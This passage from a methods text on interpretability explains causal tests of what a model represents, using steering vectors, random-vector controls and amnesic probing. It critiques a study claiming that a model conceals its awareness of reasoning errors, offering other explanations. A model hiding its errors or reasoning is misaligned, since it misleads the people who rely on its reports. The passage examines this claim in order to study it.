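Even outcome B doesn't show that the model uses the cities it represents. Showing that takes a causal test. Suppose the model chooses a warehouse for each shop's deliveries, and its choices suit the city each shop is actually in. The experimenter can subtract the average activations for shops in Leeds from the average for shops in Bristol, then add the difference to the model's activations while it chooses a warehouse for a shop in Leeds.

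If the model switches from a northern warehouse to one near Bristol, the change is consistent with what the vector represents. One control is a random vector of the same length, as in the test of Opus 4.6's knowledge of a reward. A useful second control is a vector for another property, such as the size of the shop. Adding the Bristol vector shows only that the model can use a represented city, so the experimenter should also remove the component for Leeds, as in amnesic probing, and check whether the model's choices get worse.

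Jo describes a study by Cox and colleagues (2026) in which a probe predicted a model's final answer from activations recorded before the model began to reason, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along the probe's direction flipped the answer in more than half of the cases. This steering result is much better evidence than the prediction alone that the model uses the information the probe detects.

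*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result for a different kind of content. After the first step of a mathematical solution, its probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B would get the answer wrong with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words in that step. The paper treats the gap as evidence that the model conceals its errors. But the activation can also contain information about the problem, which the classifier didn't see, so a language model given both the problem and the first step would be a fairer baseline.

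Yuan and colleagues then subtracted the probe's error direction while the model solved problems. This raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points. Replacing activations with ones from a correct solution lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 percent, and blending the two sets of activations equally lowered it to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

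The results support only the narrower conclusion that these changes don't repair the reasoning. A model could use a sign of error to decide whether to check its work, and removing that sign wouldn't correct the arithmetic. One could test for this use by adding the error direction to correct solutions and counting how often the model rechecks them. The blended activations are poor evidence either way because they made the output incoherent.

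The comparisons with the reader and with direct questions are still needed after a successful causal test, because the model might choose its warehouses using a city that anyone could infer from the conversation, or one that it would name if asked. The experimenter therefore has to run the causal test on the 50 unstated shops too, and check that the result doesn't depend on the shops whose city the reader also identified.
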